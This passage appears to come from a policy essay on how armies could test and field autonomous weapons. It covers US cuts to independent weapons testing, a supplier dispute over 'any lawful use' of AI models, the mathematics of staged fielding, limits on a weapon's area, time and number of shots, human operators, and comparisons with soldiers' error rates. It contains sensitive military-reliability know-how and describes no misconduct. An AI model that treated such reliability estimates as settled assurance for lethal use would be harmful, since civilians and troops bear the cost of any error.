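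The department justifies the cuts by the money they save, which it estimates at more than $300 million a year. That would pay for 75 firings of a $4 million missile, a quarter of the number needed to show a failure rate below one in 100, even if none fail. The armed services must test their autonomous weapons with or without oversight from the independent office. If the office mostly repeated the services' work, the cuts would do little harm. In August, Warren and her co-signatory, Representative Donald Norcross, asked what analysis supported the savings figure.

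Oversight is thinnest for weapons on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which lets new equipment skip some of the usual steps of procurement. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route. In an earlier review, GAO had urged the Pentagon to involve testers from the start and to test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but according to Warren's letter it had acted on none of them by August.

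By 31 July 2026, the testing office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also describes the removal. Warren and Norcross wrote that the justification was unclear, because the reports contained no classified information. The department's reason for cutting the office is to save money, which hardly explains taking down existing reports. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to compare a weapon's test results with its later performance, the comparison that exposed the M85.

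### When the supplier objects

A supplier can also be a check, since it may know its software's weaknesses better than the buyer does. In 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

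The White House memorandum of June requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. Commanders have good reason to want that during a battle. But "any lawful use" is a test of legality, and software can be too unreliable for a use that is lawful in principle. If suppliers can't refuse, the government's own reviewers and testers alone must decide whether the software is reliable enough.

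### Fielding in stages

An army can avoid claiming a very low failure rate at the outset by using only a few weapons at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, by Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, gives the mathematics behind the staged approach to airliners. Let P be the probability that a program has no fault that could cause the failure in question, and let f be its failure rate per use if it does have one. The probability that it gets through n uses without failing is:

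P + (1 − P)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If assessors are 90% sure that there is no such fault, they can be at least 90% sure that the program will never fail, however long it runs. The second term does shrink, and the record of past use helps there, because a program with a common fault would probably have failed already. After r uses without a failure, the probability of getting through another m is:

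[P + (1 − P)(1 − f)ʳ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − f)ʳ]

Nobody knows f, so cautious assessors take whichever value gives the lowest answer. For a long record, that answer depends only on P and on how large the next stage is compared with the record so far:

| Initial confidence that there is no fault | Next stage a tenth of the record | Equal to the record | Nine times the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 60.3% |
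| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

An observer with no prior knowledge would give a system that has run without failure only an even chance of running that long again without failing, so most of the 97.4% in the middle of the table comes from the assessors' initial confidence.

Suppose an army is 90% confident that the lock that keeps a drone inside its permitted area has no fault, and the lock has worked on 300 test flights. The army can then allow 300 missions with at least a 97.4% chance that no drone leaves its area. If none does, the lock has worked on 600 flights, and the next 600 missions have at least the same chance. If each stage doubles the total number of flights, the total passes 3 million in the 14th stage, which takes seven years at six months per stage. If each stage multiplies the total by ten, it reaches 3 million in four stages, or two years,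 but the chance that no drone leaves its area during a stage can be as low as 92.9%.

The chance of getting through all fourteen stages is at least 90%. Multiplying the 97.4% chances for each stage gives only 69%, which is too low because a fault that is the worst case for one stage can't also be the worst case for the others.

Staging also limits the damage if the army is wrong. Suppose a drone makes a wrongful attack on one mission in 1,000. Sending out 10,000 at once would cause about ten wrongful attacks. With doubling stages, there is a 91% chance of seeing at least one in the first 2,400 uses, including tests. If the first comes after the test flights, the army will probably learn of the problem after only one or two wrongful attacks. Staging also prevents a fault shared by every copy from causing failures across the whole fleet at once.

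A lock is a favourable example because engineers can plausibly argue that a simple device has no fault. Nobody can say that about a neural network that recognises targets, since it will misread some scenes. The army could instead claim, for instance, to be 90% confident that wrongful attacks happen on at most one mission in 100,000. If the drone meets that limit, the chance of a wrongful attack during the first 300 missions is at most 0.3%. But a later stage of a million missions could still include about ten wrongful attacks, so the claim can justify the early stages but not the last ones.

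A drone's record in one stage may also be weak evidence for the next. With monthly updates, the drone would go through about six versions in each six-month stage. An enemy who has found a working decoy gains most by saving it until the army relies on the drone everywhere. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini offered their account as a theory to check, and proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that passed a given set of checks would ever fail.

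### Limiting where, when and how often it can attack

In each stage, an army can also restrict what the weapon does. Directive 3000.09 requires limits on time and area, which reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose a drone passes two civilian vehicles an hour and wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 it passes. Its chance of making at least one wrongful attack is 4.7% on a 24-hour patrol and 0.1% on a half-hour mission.

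That advantage disappears if the army flies 48 short missions to do the work of one long patrol. Short missions are safer overall only if they involve less searching, for instance because scouts have found the enemy before the drone takes off.

A limit on the number of shots reduces how many mistakes a single fault can cause, though it doesn't make the first mistake less likely. A launcher with four missiles can make at most four wrongful attacks before somebody reloads it. A hundred launchers with the same fault could still make 400, so the army also needs a limit on how many launchers can operate before somebody has reviewed the results.

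Restricting the types of target can help more than either, if the permitted targets are hard to mistake for anything else. A weapon that attacks only a particular kind of military radar has an easier task than one that has to tell an army truck from a delivery van. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, makes a similar distinction between settings. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in controlled airspace, but that they can't replace human judgement on a street full of wreckage and frightened people.

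The difference is real, but the sky can be misleading too, as the Patriot shootdowns showed in airspace that the coalition controlled.

### Someone to stop it

A human operator who can stop an attack is the safeguard that governments mention most. In principle, it could greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose the limit is one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements. Showing this directly takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. But if the software proposes a wrongful attack at most once in 1,000 engagements, and the operator misses at most one in ten of those proposals, the two together meet the limit. Allowing a 2.5% risk of error for each part, testers need 3,688 engagements without a wrongful proposal, and a separate set of 36 wrongful proposals, all of which operators stop. Testers can produce those 36 by putting false targets into an exercise.

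The calculation works only if the false targets resemble the software's real mistakes and operators are as alert in war as in an exercise, and neither is likely. People who know that a test contains false targets will look for them, but an operator in war may approve hundreds of correct targets before the first wrong one appears. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had learned to trust the computer.

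The operator may also see the same misleading information as the software. In 2009 Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters at one location. People chose the target without a machine, and the shooting Ramos authorised wounded two Rangers. The operator's second opinion adds even less if the operator has only the drone's camera and the software's label to go on.

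The human safeguard still has some value. The Patriot computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, so a rule that operators must hold fire unless their own unit is in immediate danger might have saved the aircraft. Ramos suggests using software instead to warn people when their sources contradict each other, and leaving the decision to a person. This use requires less proof that the software is reliable, because a missed warning leaves the commander no worse off than having no software, unless the commander has come to rely on the warnings.

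Nobody can stop a drone once jamming has cut the link to it, so an approval that depends on an operator should apply only while the operator can see what the drone's sensors show and has time to react. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator-supervised weapon must let the operator intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Testers can measure this by timing how long operators take to recognise a mistake and comparing that with how long the weapon takes to make another.

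### Admitting to a higher failure rate

An army that has fired 300 missiles without a failure could say that it has shown a failure rate below one in 100, with 95% confidence, and that it has decided to use the missile anyway. This takes no extra testing. Commanders would then know to plan for as many as one failure in 100 shots, and to use the missile only where that rate is tolerable.

Others can also check a published number. Armies had claimed a dud rate near 1% for the M85, so deminers could show that it had failed badly in Lebanon. If the armies had said only that they were sufficiently confident in the weapon, 42 duds would not have contradicted them.

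Officials may dislike stating a limit because it seems to permit some wrongful attacks. Under a limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements, 10,000 engagements may bring ten, and few ministers want to sign a document that says so. But leaving the limit out doesn't reduce the risk, and it leaves no statement of how much risk is acceptable.

### Better than a soldier, or good enough?

Even people who want a numerical standard disagree about what to measure it against. In July 2026, Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, argued that machines can outperform human operators in some situations (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). On this view, a weapon should be acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

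Comparing the machine with people makes testing much easier if people make many mistakes. Suppose soldiers wrongly decide to shoot in one of every 100 simulated scenes, and a machine in one of every 200. Testers who accept a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the machine is better, and want an 80% chance of detecting its advantage, need about 3,700 scenes for each, which is a few weeks' work. If soldiers erred only once in 10,000 scenes and the machine half as often, the same test would take about 370,000 scenes for each. The results would still apply only to scenes like those in the test.

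The main argument for a fixed limit is that soldiers and software with the same average rate of wrongful attacks can pose very different dangers. A tired soldier's mistake is mostly limited to that soldier, while a software fault can repeat in every copy on the same day. An army could therefore require both a lower average rate than soldiers have and a ceiling on how many wrongful attacks one fault can cause before people stop the fleet. It would check the average through testing and enforce the ceiling by limiting shots and the number of weapons in use.

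Ramos objects to the comparison. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks soldiers read such scenes by inferring intent and that software can't. If he is right, software should have a higher error rate in realistic tests on such scenes. Another part of his objection does not depend on the error rate. Ramos told his commander at once that the order had been his own decision and responsibility, and a drone can't take responsibility for a decision.

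Kendall and Ramos may disagree less than it seems from their headlines, because Kendall was speaking about air forces and Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude. The harder dispute is over ground combat, where the baseline is also hardest to measure.

### The cost of waiting, and who takes the first risks

If the machine is better than soldiers, delaying its use leads to more wrongful attacks. Suppose an army fights 10,000 engagements a year, and its soldiers make a wrongful attack in one of every 100. A machine that halves that rate would prevent 50 wrongful attacks a year, and one that doubles it would add 100. If those are the only possibilities, switching at once reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks only if the army is more than two-thirds sure that its machine halves the rate.

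A small first stage improves on that choice. In 300 engagements, the good machine would make 1.5 wrongful attacks on average and the bad one six. If the army continues only when there are three or fewer wrongful attacks, the good machine passes about 93% of the time and the bad one about 15%. If the machine is bad, this stage causes three extra wrongful attacks on average, compared with 100 for a full year of use. This calculation leaves out the military harm from waiting, such as soldiers killed because they lacked a weapon the enemy had. The White House gives competition with other countries as a reason to move faster.

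The people at risk in the first 300 engagements rarely decide whether those engagements happen. A week after the White House ordered the new directive, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians in host countries. Gallego added that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an incident so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces.

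An army can choose whom to expose to the risk first. It could hold the early stages at sea or over empty ground, where the people nearest to the weapon are its own volunteers. That would delay evidence about how the weapon performs in towns, and soldiers would have to accept a risk that otherwise falls on civilians who never agreed to it.
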